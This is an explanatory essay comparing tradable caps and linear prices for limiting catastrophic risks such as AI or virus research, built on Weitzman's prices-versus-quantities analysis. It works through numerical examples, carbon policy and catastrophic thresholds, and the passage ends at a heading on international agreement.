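# Tradable caps or prices for catastrophic risk: how each works and when each fails

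## What do a tradable cap and a price each do?

A tradable cap and a price are two ways for a government to limit an activity that endangers people who have no say in it. Under a tradable cap, the government fixes the total amount of the activity, divides it into permits, and lets firms buy and sell them. Under a price, the government charges firms for each unit of the activity but does not fix the total. Economists developed both instruments to control pollution, and much of the evidence on them still comes from industrial emissions. It is harder to tell whether they also suit rarer and far larger harms, such as a disaster caused by artificial intelligence (AI) or by research on dangerous viruses.

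The case for limiting such an activity is that the firm running it keeps the gain and bears little of the loss. Suppose a developer expects to earn $10 million from a project that adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm, which is the probability times the loss, is $100 million, so on these numbers society is better off without the project. But the developer can lose no more than it owns. If it owns $1 billion, its expected loss from the disaster is $10,000, so it goes ahead. Economists call the harm that falls on outsiders an externality, which the legal scholar Hsu defines in *Prices versus quantities* as a gap between the private and the public cost of a single action.

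The government should rarely cut the activity to zero, because it is usually good for something. The standard way to decide how much to allow is to compare marginal damage with marginal control cost. Marginal damage is the expected harm added by one more unit of the activity. Marginal control cost is what it costs a firm to cut one more unit, whether through safety equipment, slower methods or lower output. Cuts are worth making until the two are equal, after which further cuts cost more than the harm they prevent.

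Regulators have traditionally told each firm how much it may emit or which equipment it must install. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for economic analysis (EPA 2024) call this "command-and-control" and list market-based approaches separately. Under such rules, a firm that finds its share very expensive to meet cannot pay another firm to cut emissions in its place. Many of the rules also do not fix total emissions. *Tools of the Trade* (EPA 2003), a guide for governments considering tradable caps, points out that they often limit the rate of emission, so emissions rise when plants run harder.

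In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou proposed charging firms for the damage they cause. *The Future of U.S. Carbon-Pricing Policy* (Stavins, 2019) says the tax on each unit should equal marginal damage at the efficient level of control. A tax or fee is a linear price if it charges the same amount for every unit, however many units a firm produces. The firm cuts every unit that costs less to cut than the tax and pays the tax on the rest.

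Tradable permits came later, proposed separately by Thomas Crocker in 1966 and J. H. Dales in 1968. The regulator sets a total for a fixed period, often a year, and hands out or sells permits that add up to it. Each firm measures and reports what it produces. At the end of the period, it surrenders one permit per unit, or pays a penalty if it has too few. New firms have to get their permits from the same total, so their entry raises the price of a permit without changing the total.

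### Two firms and twelve permits

Firms A and B each create 10 units of risk, and the government wants no more than 12 in all. (Defining a "unit of risk" is itself difficult.) If x is the number of units a firm has cut, A's marginal control cost is x and B's is 3x. Summing these marginal costs gives a total cost of x²/2 for A and 3x²/2 for B.

Start with a non-tradable limit of 6 units per firm. Each firm cuts 4. This costs A 8 and B 24, or 32 together.

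Now suppose each firm gets 6 permits and can trade them. A could cut a fifth unit for 4.5, while B would save 10.5 by not cutting its fourth. If A sells B one permit, they share a gain of 6. A second sale yields a gain of 2. A third would cost A 6.5 and save B only 4.5, so they stop. A has now cut 6 units and B has cut 2, for a total cost of 18 + 6 = 24. Both firms now have a marginal control cost of 6, which is also the permit price in a competitive market.

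Two equations give the same answer. The cuts must add up to 8, and the marginal costs must be equal, which makes A's cut three times B's. The only solution is for A to cut 6 and B to cut 2.

A tax of 6 per unit achieves the same result without permits. A cuts 6 units, because cutting another would cost it more than the tax. B stops at 2 for the same reason. Twelve units remain, and the total cost of the cuts is again 24. Under either instrument, A makes three quarters of the cuts without the government telling it to. As Hsu notes, the government decides only the total or the tax rate and leaves the rest to the firms.

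The cap needs a penalty high enough to make firms comply. If the fine for a missing permit were 4, and the firm did not have to make up the shortfall later, no firm would pay 6 for a permit, and the cap would in effect become a tax of 4. EPA's *Tools of the Trade* therefore advises that penalties should exceed the cost of compliance.

Other taxes have matching caps too, just as a tax of 6 matches 12 permits. A tax of t leads A to cut t units and B to cut t/3, which leaves 20 − 4t/3 units in all (for any tax up to 10, at which point A has nothing left to cut). A tax of 3 matches a cap of 16, and a tax of 9 matches a cap of 8. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, credits W. David Montgomery with the rigorous proof, in 1972, that every tax has a matching total of permits and vice versa. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) note that fisheries economists have shown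 the same equivalence between tradable fishing quotas and taxes.

All of this assumes full information: the regulator knows the firms' costs. She could not have picked a tax of 6 to reach 12 units without knowing both cost curves. With a cap, she can reach 12 without knowing them, but she cannot then say what it will cost or whether 12 was a sensible total. In *Prices vs. Quantities*, the 1974 paper on which most later work on this choice builds, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that naming the right price takes exactly the same information as naming the right quantity. He therefore rejected the argument, sometimes made for prices, that they require the regulator to know less. Any reason to prefer one instrument, he argued, has to come from what the regulator does not know, and above all from mistakes about costs.

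### Who gets the money

Trading determines who makes the cuts. Who pays whom is a separate question, and the payments can be larger than the cost of the cuts.

| | Limit of 6 per firm, no trading | Cap of 12, 6 free permits each | Cap of 12, all permits auctioned | Tax of 6 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units cut by A | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Units cut by B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cost of the cuts | 32 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
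| A's total bill | 8 | 6 | 42 | 42 |
| B's total bill | 24 | 18 | 54 | 54 |
| Government revenue | 0 | 0 | 72 | 72 |

With free permits, A sells two to B for 12 and the government receives nothing. With an auction, the government collects 6 for each of the 12 permits, and the firms pay what they would have paid in tax. A firm that got its permits free has the same reason to cut as one that bought them, because it could sell each permit it does not use for 6. The cuts therefore do not depend on who gets the free permits. If the government gave all 12 to B, B would use 8 and sell 4 to A, and A would still cut 6, but A would pay 42 and B would make a net gain of 18.

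A tax can also copy free permits. Stavins describes a tax with tradable exemptions, under which each firm may create some units untaxed and sell any part of the exemption it does not use. With an exemption of 6 units per firm, the bills match those in the free-permit column. *The Relative Merits of Carbon Pricing Instruments* (Stavins 2022) concludes that an apparent choice between two distinct instruments can be a choice of design details along a continuum. This seems right about money, since a free cap and an ordinary tax differ there only in who keeps the 72.

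Governments have nonetheless used the two kinds of revenue differently. In figures cited in Stavins's 2019 paper, about 70% of the money from auctioned carbon permits went to green spending, while 72% of carbon tax revenue went back to taxpayers or into general budgets. Giving permits away costs the economy as well as the government, because the lost revenue could have paid for cuts to other taxes that discourage work or investment. In one set of estimates he reports, a US carbon cap with free permits costs the economy 200% more than one that auctions permits and uses the proceeds to cut corporate taxes. The estimates predate the 2017 US tax cuts, which would shrink that gap.

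None of the payments in the table go directly to the people who bear the risk. They benefit from the smaller total, and whether they receive any of the 72 depends on how the government uses it.

### What the example took for granted

The example so far assumes that every unit does the same harm. If B's laboratory stands in a crowded city and each of its units does twice the harm of one of A's, trading makes people worse off even though the cap holds. Under the fixed limit, each firm created 6 units, so harm would be 6 + 12 = 18. After B bought permits, A created 4 units and B created 8, so harm would rise to 4 + 16 = 20. *Tools of the Trade* calls this a hotspot and suggests limits on individual sources where a hotspot threatens. A tax of 6 on every unit has the same problem, because it also leaves 8 units in the city.

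Both a cap and a tax also require someone to count the units, because a firm that can hide a unit avoids needing a permit or paying tax for it. EPA's *When Cap and Trade Is Appropriate* lists consistent and accurate measurement among the conditions for using cap and trade, along with control costs that differ between sources and strong regulatory institutions. Sulphur dioxide from power stations met these conditions well enough for a national trading programme, which Congress created in 1990 and which EPA calls highly effective. EPA ran the programme, so it is hardly a neutral judge, but sulphur dioxide was well suited to trading because it came from many sources and spread over a wide region, and plants could measure it.

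The two firms in the example stand for a market with many buyers and sellers, none of whom can move the price alone. If only two firms were trading, they would haggle, and the price could settle well away from 6. Stavins lists concentration among permit holders and the cost of arranging trades among the things that can make a real permit market perform worse than the theory predicts.

The largest assumption was the total of 12 units, which is efficient only if marginal damage at that level is 6. Suppose that each unit does 9 of expected harm instead. The efficient total is then 8 units, with a tax of 9. Staying at 12 brings the sum of harm and control costs to 132, compared with 126 at the efficient total. The loss of 6 is nearly as large as the 8 that trading saved. Weitzman was scathing about economists who praise prices for achieving a given output cheaply, "as if this result were of any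 more than secondary interest" when the price itself may be wrong. The same criticism applies to caps, because the total may be wrong. EPA advises that a trading programme's total should either be expected to deal with the harm at acceptable cost or be achievable with the available controls. A regulator can meet the second standard while knowing nothing about how much harm the permitted total will do.

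### Nonlinear, contested and hard to measure

Catastrophic risks put these assumptions under strain, and three of their properties do most of the damage.

A risk is nonlinear when the harm from one more unit, called the marginal damage, depends on how many units there already are. The marginal damage may jump at some level. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights, where too few would mean disaster and any beyond that number would add nothing.

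A risk is contested when informed people estimate it very differently from the same evidence and cannot settle the disagreement before someone has to decide. For example, one virologist might put the chance of an experiment starting an epidemic at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10 million, with no record of similar accidents to check either estimate against.

A risk is hard to measure when a regulator cannot observe, at a bearable cost, how much of it a particular firm creates. She then has no quantity to compare with the firm's permits or multiply by a tax rate. Weitzman gives the example of an open-pit mine that pollutes nearby waterways. It may be impossible to record how much pollution seeps into the ground, but fairly simple to check that the mine has installed the required equipment.

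## Which instrument does less damage when the regulator misjudges costs?

A regulator who caps or prices a dangerous activity has to guess what it will cost firms to cut back. If she guesses wrong, the error changes the permit price under a cap and the total amount of the activity under a price. The central result of Weitzman's 1974 paper is a formula that compares the losses from a wrong guess under each instrument, and a small example shows where it comes from.

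A firm's marginal control cost is what it saves by creating one more unit instead of cutting it, so it is also the firm's marginal gain from the activity. Suppose the firms' combined marginal gain is 30 − 2q when they create q units in total, and marginal damage is 0.5q. Both equal 6 at 12 units, so the regulator can set either a cap of 12 units or a tax of 6 per unit.

The marginal gain may turn out to be 2 higher or 2 lower than she expected, with equal probability. If it is 2 higher, a cap holds the total at 12 and the permit price rises from 6 to 8. Under a tax, firms expand to 13 units, where their marginal gain has fallen from 8 back to 6. The thirteenth unit is therefore worth 7 to them. It does 6.25 of harm, since marginal damage rises from 6 to 6.5. Society is therefore 0.75 better off under the tax than under the cap.

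If the marginal gain is 2 lower, firms under the tax stop at 11 units. The twelfth would have been worth 5 to them and caused 5.75 of harm, so the tax is again better than the cap by 0.75.

The cap becomes the better instrument if harm rises more steeply. Suppose marginal damage is zero up to 11 units and then rises by 6 with each further unit. It is still 6 at 12 units, so the regulator again chooses between a cap of 12 and a tax of 6. When the gain is high, firms under the tax add a thirteenth unit, which is still worth 7 but now does 9 of harm. When the gain is low, they give up a twelfth unit that was worth 5 and would have done only 3 of harm. In both cases, the result is 2 worse under the tax than under the cap.

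Neither instrument gets the total exactly right. Here is how far each one misses when the marginal gain is 2 higher than expected:

| | Marginal damage rises by 0.5 per unit | Marginal damage rises by 6 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Best total, given the true costs | 12.8 | 12.25 |
| Total under the cap | 12 | 12 |
| Total under the tax | 13 | 13 |
| Loss under the cap | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Loss under the tax | 0.05 | 2.25 |

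When costs differ from the regulator's estimate, a cap allows no adjustment, and a tax makes firms adjust too much. The tax comes close to the best adjustment when marginal damage is nearly flat, because that adjustment is large. When marginal damage is steep, the best adjustment is small, so the cap is the smaller mistake.

### The formula

Suppose the marginal gain falls with slope b and marginal damage rises with slope d. A random shock u, with mean zero and variance s² (the average of u²), shifts the marginal gain up or down. The regulator expects the two curves to cross at a value p and sets either a tax of p or the matching cap. The advantage of the tax over the cap follows in five steps.

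1. Firms paying the tax expand until their marginal gain falls back to p. Each extra unit lowers it by b, so the total moves by u/b.
2. Over those extra units, the marginal gain falls from p + u to p and averages p + u/2. Multiplying by u/b gives firms a gain of pu/b + u²/(2b).
3. Marginal damage rises from p to p + du/b over the same units. The added harm is pu/b + du²/(2b²).
4. Subtracting the harm from the gain leaves u²(b − d)/(2b²).
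5. Averaging over all possible shocks replaces u² with s².

The expected advantage of the price over the cap is therefore s²(b − d)/(2b²). In the example, b is 2 and s² is 4. With d = 0.5, the formula gives 4 × 1.5/8 = 0.75 in favour of the price. With d = 6, it gives 4 × (−4)/8 = −2, so the cap wins by 2. (Weitzman worked with a good such as clean air, so his version has a falling marginal benefit where this one has a rising marginal damage.)

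The price does better if marginal gain falls faster than marginal damage rises, and the cap does better if marginal gain falls more slowly. The variance, s², affects the size of the advantage but not which instrument has it. If the regulator knew the costs exactly, s² would be zero and the two instruments would perform equally well, as they did for the two firms with known costs.

Weitzman derived the formula under several restrictions. He treated both curves as straight lines near the chosen total, which is reasonable only if the uncertainty about costs is fairly small. In his model, a cost shock moves the marginal cost curve up or down without changing its slope. The regulator can announce only one number and can't change it for a while.

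Weisbach (2009), in *Instrument Choice Is Instrument Design*, objects to applying the last two restrictions to climate policy, arguing that a government can revise a tax or a cap as it learns and can make the charge depend on the amount emitted. With enough such flexibility, he says, the difference between the instruments disappears. The regulator in the example could discover her mistake quickly, because a permit price of 8 would reveal it as clearly as a total of 13. The formula measures the loss until she acts on the discovery. That loss is small if she can revise her policy every year, and larger if a legislature has to vote on each change.

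### When a linear price does better

A price works best when every unit does the same harm. The regulator can then set the tax equal to that harm and let firms choose the total. She does not need to know their costs, because firms will cut exactly those units whose harm exceeds the cost of cutting them.

The regulator still needs information about quantities as well as harm to decide whether a policy is worth introducing. *Prices Versus Quantities Revisited* (DiPasquale, Glaeser and colleagues, 2026) points out that a policy with high fixed costs, such as congestion charging, may not be worth introducing if it affects little activity.

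Marginal damage can be nearly flat even when the possible disaster is enormous. The developer's project described earlier had a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster and added $100 million of expected harm. If 100 such projects run independently, the chance of disaster is about 1 in 1,000. The next project adds $99.9 million, slightly less than the first, because it makes a difference only if none of the others has already caused the disaster. Marginal damage is almost flat, so on these numbers a price does better than a cap. The case is different if the projects make one another more dangerous or if harm jumps at some threshold.

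A linear price also works best when each source is small. A small source cannot change marginal damage much, so one rate can be roughly right for all its units. If a single laboratory could push the total from 11 to 13 in the steep example, marginal damage would range from 0 to 12 across its units, and no single rate would fit them all.

Having many small sources helps in another way if their costs are unrelated, because unexpectedly high costs at some firms offset unexpectedly low costs at others. Weitzman used this to show that a price performs better relative to fixed quotas as the number of independent firms grows. In the steep example, the price does worse than a quota by 2 when there is one firm. If the activity is instead divided among ten firms with the same combined cost curve, each with an independent shock of variance 4, his formula for many firms puts the price ahead of fixed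 quotas by 0.7. The price does better because it moves units to the firms that turn out to value them most, while the total hardly changes.

A tradable cap moves the units in the same way but keeps the total fixed, and in this example it beats the price by 0.2. Weitzman noted that tradable rights combine the firms' costs into one curve, so his original formula applies again. Having many independent sources therefore strongly favors a price over rigid quotas, but it mostly just reduces the difference between a price and a tradable cap. If the surprises are common to all firms, as when energy prices rise, even that reduction disappears.

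The cap does better when firms have many ways to cut at about the same cost. Hsu explains that a small mistake in the tax can then produce a very large error in the total, because all those cuts become worthwhile or stop being worthwhile at nearly the same tax. If the marginal damage slope stays at the original 0.5 but the marginal gain falls by only 0.25 per unit instead of 2, a shock of 2 moves the total by 8 units under the price, and the price does worse than the cap by 8.

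Choosing the wrong instrument can also do more harm in one direction than the other. With b at 2 and s² at 4, the price's advantage over the cap is at most 1, when marginal damage is perfectly flat, but its disadvantage grows without limit as marginal damage gets steeper. Weitzman thought this asymmetry would often lead planners who were unsure of the slopes to choose the cap, as the "more conservative" instrument. He also showed that the cap's advantage grows if the regulator is unsure how strongly firms will respond to a price.

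This is a good reason for caution where harm could plausibly rise steeply. It is a weaker reason for the independent projects above, where marginal damage is flat by construction. The slopes are harder to estimate in a real case. Hsu doubts that regulators can reliably tell a flat cost curve from a steep one even in electricity generation, which they have studied and regulated for decades.

### Why disputed harm does not favour either instrument

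The formula includes uncertainty about costs but not about damage. This is surprising, because people who worry about catastrophe usually disagree far more about the harm than about the cost of avoiding it.

With the flatter marginal damage curve, if each unit does 3 more harm than the regulator believed, the best total is 10.8 rather than 12. Under a cap of 12, the unexpected harm is 36. A tax of 6 leads to 11 or 13 units, depending on costs, so the unexpected harm is 33 or 39, which also averages 36. Firms respond to their own costs and the tax, so the extra harm does not affect their choices. *Uncertainty and the Choice of Pollution Control Instruments* (Adar and Griffin, 1976) likewise concludes that pollution taxes, standards and auctioned rights do equally well on average when only marginal damage is uncertain.

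If one virologist thinks an experiment is 10,000 times as dangerous as another does, their disagreement matters a great deal for how strict the policy should be, but it is not by itself a reason to choose a cap over a price, or a price over a cap. A government that acts on a bad estimate of the danger will allow too much or too little risk under either.

A disagreement about how steeply harm rises does affect the comparison, because the slope appears in the formula. If the regulator gives equal weight to slopes of 0.5 and 6, the average is 3.25 and the cap's advantage is 0.625. This assumes she can assign probabilities to the rival views, which she may be unable to do when there is no record of past disasters. She may also be unable to assign probabilities to costs, and without them there is no variance to put into the formula.

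There is also an important exception, which Weitzman put in a footnote. Damage uncertainty drops out only if it is unrelated to the uncertainty about costs. Let marginal damage shift by φ for every 1 that the marginal gain shifts. Firms paying a tax still expand by u/b, but each extra unit now does φu more harm than before. On average this takes φs²/b away from the advantage of the price. The price then wins only if

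d/b < 1 − 2φ.

With b = 2 and d = 0.5, the price loses its advantage once φ exceeds 0.375. At φ = 0.5, an advantage of 0.75 becomes a disadvantage of 0.25. This happens because, when φ is positive, firms under a price expand just when their activity has become more harmful. If a new technique made a type of virus experiment both more valuable and more dangerous, a fixed tax would let laboratories run more of the experiments, while a cap would not.

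*Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice* (Stavins 1996) argued that economists had been wrong to treat this as a minor exception. It found that, with plausible values, the correlation can turn a recommendation for a price into one for a cap. *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed* (Karp and Traeger 2018) describes one of Stavins's examples, ground-level ozone. A sunny day creates more ozone and makes it costlier to control. If people also spend more time outdoors, they breathe more of it, so marginal damage rises together with marginal control cost.

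Stavins thought a reversal in favour of the price was less likely, and the numbers above support this view. With d = 6, a reversal would require φ to be below −1, meaning that marginal damage would have to fall by more than 1 for every 1 that the marginal gain rose.

The correlation also weakens the usual advice to use a tax when marginal damage is constant. In the formula, a cap beats a tax even when d is zero, if φ is greater than a half. Stranlund (2015), in *A Note on Correlated Uncertainty and Hybrid Environmental Policies*, compared a simple tax with permits combined with price controls. He found that when the two uncertainties are correlated, constant marginal damage is neither necessary nor sufficient for the tax to be the best policy.

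### Carbon and other harms that accumulate

The best-known application of Weitzman's formula is to carbon dioxide, and for decades it favoured a tax. Carbon dioxide is a stock pollutant, which means its harm depends on how much has accumulated in the atmosphere, where it stays for more than a century. One year's emissions add only a little to the total, so the next tonne does nearly the same harm whether that year's emissions are somewhat high or low, and d is therefore close to zero. *Taxes Versus Quotas for a Stock Pollutant* (Karp and Hoel, 1998) extended the comparison to such pollutants and again found that a tax is more likely to be the better instrument when costs are more sharply curved than damage.

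In *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*, Pizer (1997) simulated the world economy and climate with many uncertain inputs, including emissions growth and the cost of cutting emissions. The best tax produced an expected gain of $337 billion, compared with $69 billion for the best permit policy. Permit targets slightly stricter than the best one caused dramatic losses. Pizer traced the result to flat marginal damage, which follows from standard assumptions about how climate change does harm. Those assumptions included a smooth damage function, so the simulation did not test how a tax would perform if damage rose suddenly.

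During the recession of 2009, carbon dioxide emissions fell by 6.6% in the US and 7.2% in the European Union, mostly because economies were producing less. In a permit market covering power stations in nine north-eastern US states, the auction price dropped by 30% between June and September. Hsu regards years like this as a missed opportunity under a cap, because emissions are already below the limit and firms have no reason to cut further, even though cuts may be unusually cheap. Under a tax, firms would have kept paying for every tonne. He acknowledges that in a boom the cap creates the stronger incentive.

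Karp and Traeger accept that marginal damage from carbon is nearly flat, but deny that this settles the choice between a cap and a price, because cost surprises can last. If clean technology unexpectedly becomes cheaper, firms' marginal control costs fall this year and stay lower in later years, because the technology remains available. Future emissions will then be lower than expected, and so will the future stock of carbon. If harm rises faster than in proportion to the stock, a tonne emitted today will do less damage over its lifetime, so the cheaper technology lowers the marginal damage curve as well as the marginal cost curve.

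This is the correlation that Stavins described, but here it arises whenever both the pollutant and the cost surprise persist, without needing a coincidence like sunny weather. Under a tax, firms respond to the cheaper technology by cutting emissions sharply, even though the cuts are worth less than the regulator expected. Since d/b is nearly zero for carbon, the condition above implies that a cap does better than a tax if φ is greater than about a half, that is, if the invention lowers marginal damage by more than about half as much as it lowers today's marginal control cost.

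Slow adoption makes that more likely. If only a few firms adopt the new technology at first, control costs fall a little now and much more later. Today's marginal damage already reflects the whole future fall in emissions, so it can drop a long way relative to today's costs. Karp and Traeger show that at a certain speed of adoption, a cap leads to exactly the best outcome despite the regulator's ignorance.

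Karp and Traeger then quantify the argument, assuming a government that revises its policy every five years and discounts the future at 1.5% a year. In the main case, the cap does better if firms adopt less than 30% of an innovation within five years. They estimate from data on patents and emissions that the actual share is about 30%, which makes the two instruments roughly equal. The threshold rises to 53% if the climate responds more strongly to emissions, and to 80% if damage rises more steeply with warming. If both are true, the cap always does better. It also does better in every case they tried with a discount rate of 0.5%.

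These results depend on which surprises the model includes. Karp and Traeger concentrate on technology and leave out temporary shocks such as recessions, because a government can observe a recession and adjust its policy. A government that does not adjust has a further reason to prefer a tax, which the model omits. The argument for a cap also assumes that each extra tonne does more harm as the stock grows. If every tonne did the same harm, cheaper technology would not change that harm and a tax would be better. Karp and Traeger say that caps are not always better for carbon, but their results remove the near-certainty with which many economists recommended a tax.

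Later work has largely supported their reasoning. *Prices versus Quantities Revisited* (Berreby, Wang and Wang, 2021) models two economies that share a stock pollutant and finds that the shifts in the curves matter as much as the ratio of their slopes. *The role of information and market concentration in regulation* (Karp, 2025), written for a January 2026 conference, argues that economists should treat positive correlation between costs and damage as the normal case. *Smart Cap* (Karp and Traeger, 2025) proposes improving the cap itself by letting it expand or contract with the permit price, which removes the loss caused by the regulator's ignorance of costs.

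Karp and Traeger expect the same problem wherever harm depends on firms' cumulative activity, which is true of only some catastrophic risks. The chance that a virus escapes during an experiment largely ends when the experiment ends and the laboratory destroys its samples, so Weitzman's original comparison of slopes is a reasonable place to start. But a published method for making the virus more dangerous remains available, so each publication adds to a stock of such methods. A regulator of publications would also have to ask whether lasting changes in the cost of caution alter the harm that today's publications will do.

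The ranking also depends on the number of firms, which is especially relevant to technologies that only a few organisations can afford to develop. Karp finds that with many competing firms, the condition given above, d/b < 1 − 2φ, determines the ranking. With only a few, each has an incentive to understate its demand for permits to keep the price down, and some permits don't reach the firms that would gain most from them. Under a tax, participants that are themselves harmed by the total have some reason to hold back, and more reason when there are fewer of them. This could matter for a handful of countries facing a common danger, but much less for a company that can lose no more than its assets in a disaster.

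## Does a catastrophic threshold settle the matter for a cap?

A threshold is a level of activity beyond which expected harm rises abruptly. Marginal damage is then extremely steep, so by Weitzman's comparison of slopes a cap should do much better than a price. The argument has four steps:

1. Harm jumps once the total passes a certain level.
2. A cap set below that level keeps the total below it.
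3. A price cannot guarantee this, because the total then depends on costs that the regulator does not know.
4. A government should therefore choose a cap.

Pizer (2003) suspected in *Climate Change Catastrophes* that this kind of gut feeling explained why climate negotiators kept discussing emission limits when most economic studies recommended a tax. The feeling is reasonable, but whether it justifies a cap depends on how sound each step of the reasoning is.

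In the earlier market, firms' marginal gain is 30 − 2q, give or take 2, and marginal damage is 0.5q. Suppose a disaster also does 100 of harm if the total exceeds 12 units. A cap of 12 prevents the disaster, but under a tax of 6, firms expand to 13 units whenever the gain is high. That happens half the time, so the expected loss from the disaster is 50.

But the regulator can raise the tax to 8. Firms then stop at 12 units when the gain is high and at 10 when it is low, so the disaster never happens. In the low case, society gives up two units that would have been worth 12 in total and done 11 of harm, a loss of 1. On average, the cap improves on no regulation by 110.5 and the tax by 110. Nearly all of this improvement comes from avoiding the disaster, which both instruments do.

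A price can therefore keep the total below the threshold if the regulator knows how large the firms' gain could plausibly be. The less she knows, the greater the loss from setting a safe tax. If the gain could be 4 higher or lower than expected, the safe tax is 10, firms stop at 8 units in the low case, and the cap's advantage over the tax grows from 0.5 to 2. If there is no limit to how profitable the activity might become, no tax is completely safe, which favors a cap for a new technology whose value nobody can predict. But a cap has a similar weakness if the fine for exceeding it is too low.

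### Pizer's simulations

Pizer made the same comparison for the world economy with the model from his 1997 study, which he had adapted from one by the economist William Nordhaus. Warming of T degrees Celsius above the pre-industrial level destroys a share of each year's output equal to

D(T/3)ᵏ / (1 + D(T/3)ᵏ).

D is roughly the share lost at 3 degrees, and k determines how abruptly the damage rises after that. Earlier studies had set k at 2, which makes damage roughly quadratic. With D at its benchmark value of 1.3%, the formula gives these losses:

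| Warming | k = 2 | k = 6 | k = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 °C | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 4 °C | 2.3% | 6.8% | 29% |
| 5 °C | 3.5% | 22% | 86% |
| 6 °C | 4.9% | 45% | 98% |

For each value of k, Pizer searched for the taxes and the caps that produced the largest expected gain. With k at 2, the best price policy gained $138 billion and the best cap gained $20 billion. Both figures are lower than in his 1997 study, probably because the later study compares policies over only fifty years. The cap gained more than the price only when k reached about 6, where 6 degrees of warming destroys nearly half of world output, and its advantage never exceeded 10% of the gain. With k at 12, each policy gained more than $34 trillion, and the cap gained just over $600 billion more than the price, or about 2%.

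The shape of the damage curve had a much larger effect on how strict the policy should be. The best tax rose from about $8 per tonne of carbon in 2010 to $30 in 2060 with k at 2, and from $35 to more than $500 with k at 12. The best cap let emissions grow from 13 billion tonnes of carbon a year to nearly 34 billion with k at 2, but with k at 12 it started at 10 billion and fell below 8 billion.

The percentage gap is small partly because, as in the example, avoiding a catastrophe is worth so much that the difference between two ways of avoiding it looks small. In dollars, however, the wrong choice costs more when a catastrophe is possible. The cap's lead of $600 billion is about five times the $118 billion by which the price led with quadratic damage.

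Pizer replies that other differences between the instruments, such as how well the government enforces them or uses the revenue, probably grow with the size of the gain and could outweigh the cap's advantage. This seems right, since a tax that was two percentage points more likely than a cap to survive politically would be worth about $680 billion more for that reason alone. The same calculation would favour the cap if it were more likely to survive.

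The results also depend on strong assumptions. Pizer assumes that everyone knows damage starts to climb at 3 degrees, and that the government sets its taxes or caps for the whole period in advance and never revises them. Emissions are also assumed to fall to 6 billion tonnes of carbon a year after 2060 at no cost, so the simulations compare policies only for the fifty years before then. Pizer added this last assumption because events in the distant future would otherwise dominate the comparison, but it removes much of the danger. With no climate policy, the chance of losing more than half of world output by 2100 is 5% if emissions fall this way and 18% if they don't.

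In *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, Pizer and Prest (2016) studied what happens when governments do revise their policies. In their model, firms can trade permits across time, so today's permit price equals the price firms expect later. The government can therefore influence today's price by revising the later cap, and in theory it can reach the best outcome in every period. It cannot do this with a tax, because the rate stays fixed until the next revision. For climate policy, they estimate the cap's advantage at $2 billion over five years, but they find that a price can again be better if politics drives some of the revisions.

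Letting firms save permits for later years is dangerous if the catastrophic threshold depends on activity in a single year, because firms could use several years' permits at once and cross it. This matters less for carbon, where the harm depends on the accumulated stock.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Pizer assumed a known threshold because the case for a cap depends on knowing it. If the threshold is uncertain, expected damage is an average of sudden jumps at different levels, so it rises gradually. He calls this smearing. In his illustration, damage follows the steep curve with k at 6, but the temperature at which it starts to rise sharply has a 95% chance of lying between −3 and +9 degrees. Expected damage then looks much like a quadratic curve, and a price again does better than a cap.

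In the small market, suppose the disaster does 75 of harm and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 5 and 20 units. Within that range, each unit raises the chance of disaster by one fifteenth and so adds 5 of expected harm. Marginal damage rises to 0.5q + 5, but its slope doesn't change. The best total falls from 12 to 10, and the matching tax rises from 6 to 10. The price is still better than the cap by 0.75, the same margin as without the disaster.

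At 10 units, however, society accepts a one in three chance of the disaster, which is tolerable only because the disaster is fairly small compared with the gains from the activity. If the disaster did 300 of harm instead, each unit in the range would add 20 to expected harm, and the best total would be 5, the highest level that is certain to be safe. Marginal damage jumps from 2.5 to 22.5 at that level, and a cap of 5 does better than the best single tax by 3.

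Uncertainty about the threshold therefore does not always make a price the better choice. If a disaster is so bad that society wants to stay below every level where the threshold might be, the lowest such level acts like a known threshold. But in practice there may be no clear lowest level, because experts may assign ever smaller chances to lower levels without reaching zero. Pizer's illustration also uses very wide uncertainty, which even includes temperatures below the pre-industrial level. With narrower uncertainty, the expected damage curve would stay steeper.

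A regulator who cannot locate the threshold can still calculate a tax if she can estimate how the activity changes the chance of disaster. *Pricing Carbon and Adjusting Capital to Fend off Climate Catastrophes* (van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw, 2018) models a sudden, lasting fall in the world economy's productivity, with a yearly chance that rises with the carbon in the atmosphere. The tax on a tonne of carbon depends on how much the tonne raises that chance in each future year, multiplied by the loss if the disaster happens and discounted to the present. If emissions had no effect on the chance, this tax would be zero however large the loss. The tax is higher if the chance rises at an increasing rate as carbon accumulates.

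This does not make a tax better than a cap, since a permit market could produce the same carbon price. Nor does it help much when experts disagree about how the chance of disaster depends on the activity.

### Capping a precursor of the harm

The second step of the argument assumes that the government can cap the quantity that has the threshold. Climate damage depends on temperature, but governments can only limit the emissions that cause warming. In Pizer's model, between 50% and 78% of emitted carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a long time, and doubling the atmospheric amount eventually warms the planet by between 1.46 and 4.39 degrees. The same cap can therefore be safe or disastrous, depending on how the climate responds.

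Suppose that in the earlier market with a known threshold of 12, the units are equally likely to count as 0.8 each or 1.2 each towards it. A cap of 12 would then cause the disaster half the time, because 12 units could count as 14.4. To be safe, the regulator would have to set the cap at 10. Half the time this would be stricter than necessary, because 15 units would be safe if each counted as 0.8.

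Under a price, the regulator has to be too strict in most cases because she does not know how firms will respond. She also has to be too strict under a cap on a precursor, because she does not know how the climate will respond. Pizer gives the cap's excess strictness as his second reason for the small gap between the instruments. His cap made the whole range of outcomes cooler, including many that would have been safe anyway, whereas a direct cap on temperature would have removed only the outcomes above the limit. He did not simulate a direct cap, so his results do not show how much of the small gap comes from this excess strictness and how much from the large value of avoiding catastrophe.

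Governments also have to decide how safe a cap on a precursor should be. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 treated 2 degrees of warming as the limit, and the Paris Agreement later aimed to stay well below it. *The risk of climate ruin* points out that the political process never made clear what chance of missing the target was acceptable. Without that number, nobody can convert a temperature limit into a limit on total emissions. Limits on the computing power used for AI raise the same question, since computing power is also only a precursor of the harm.

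### Will countries agree to the cap?

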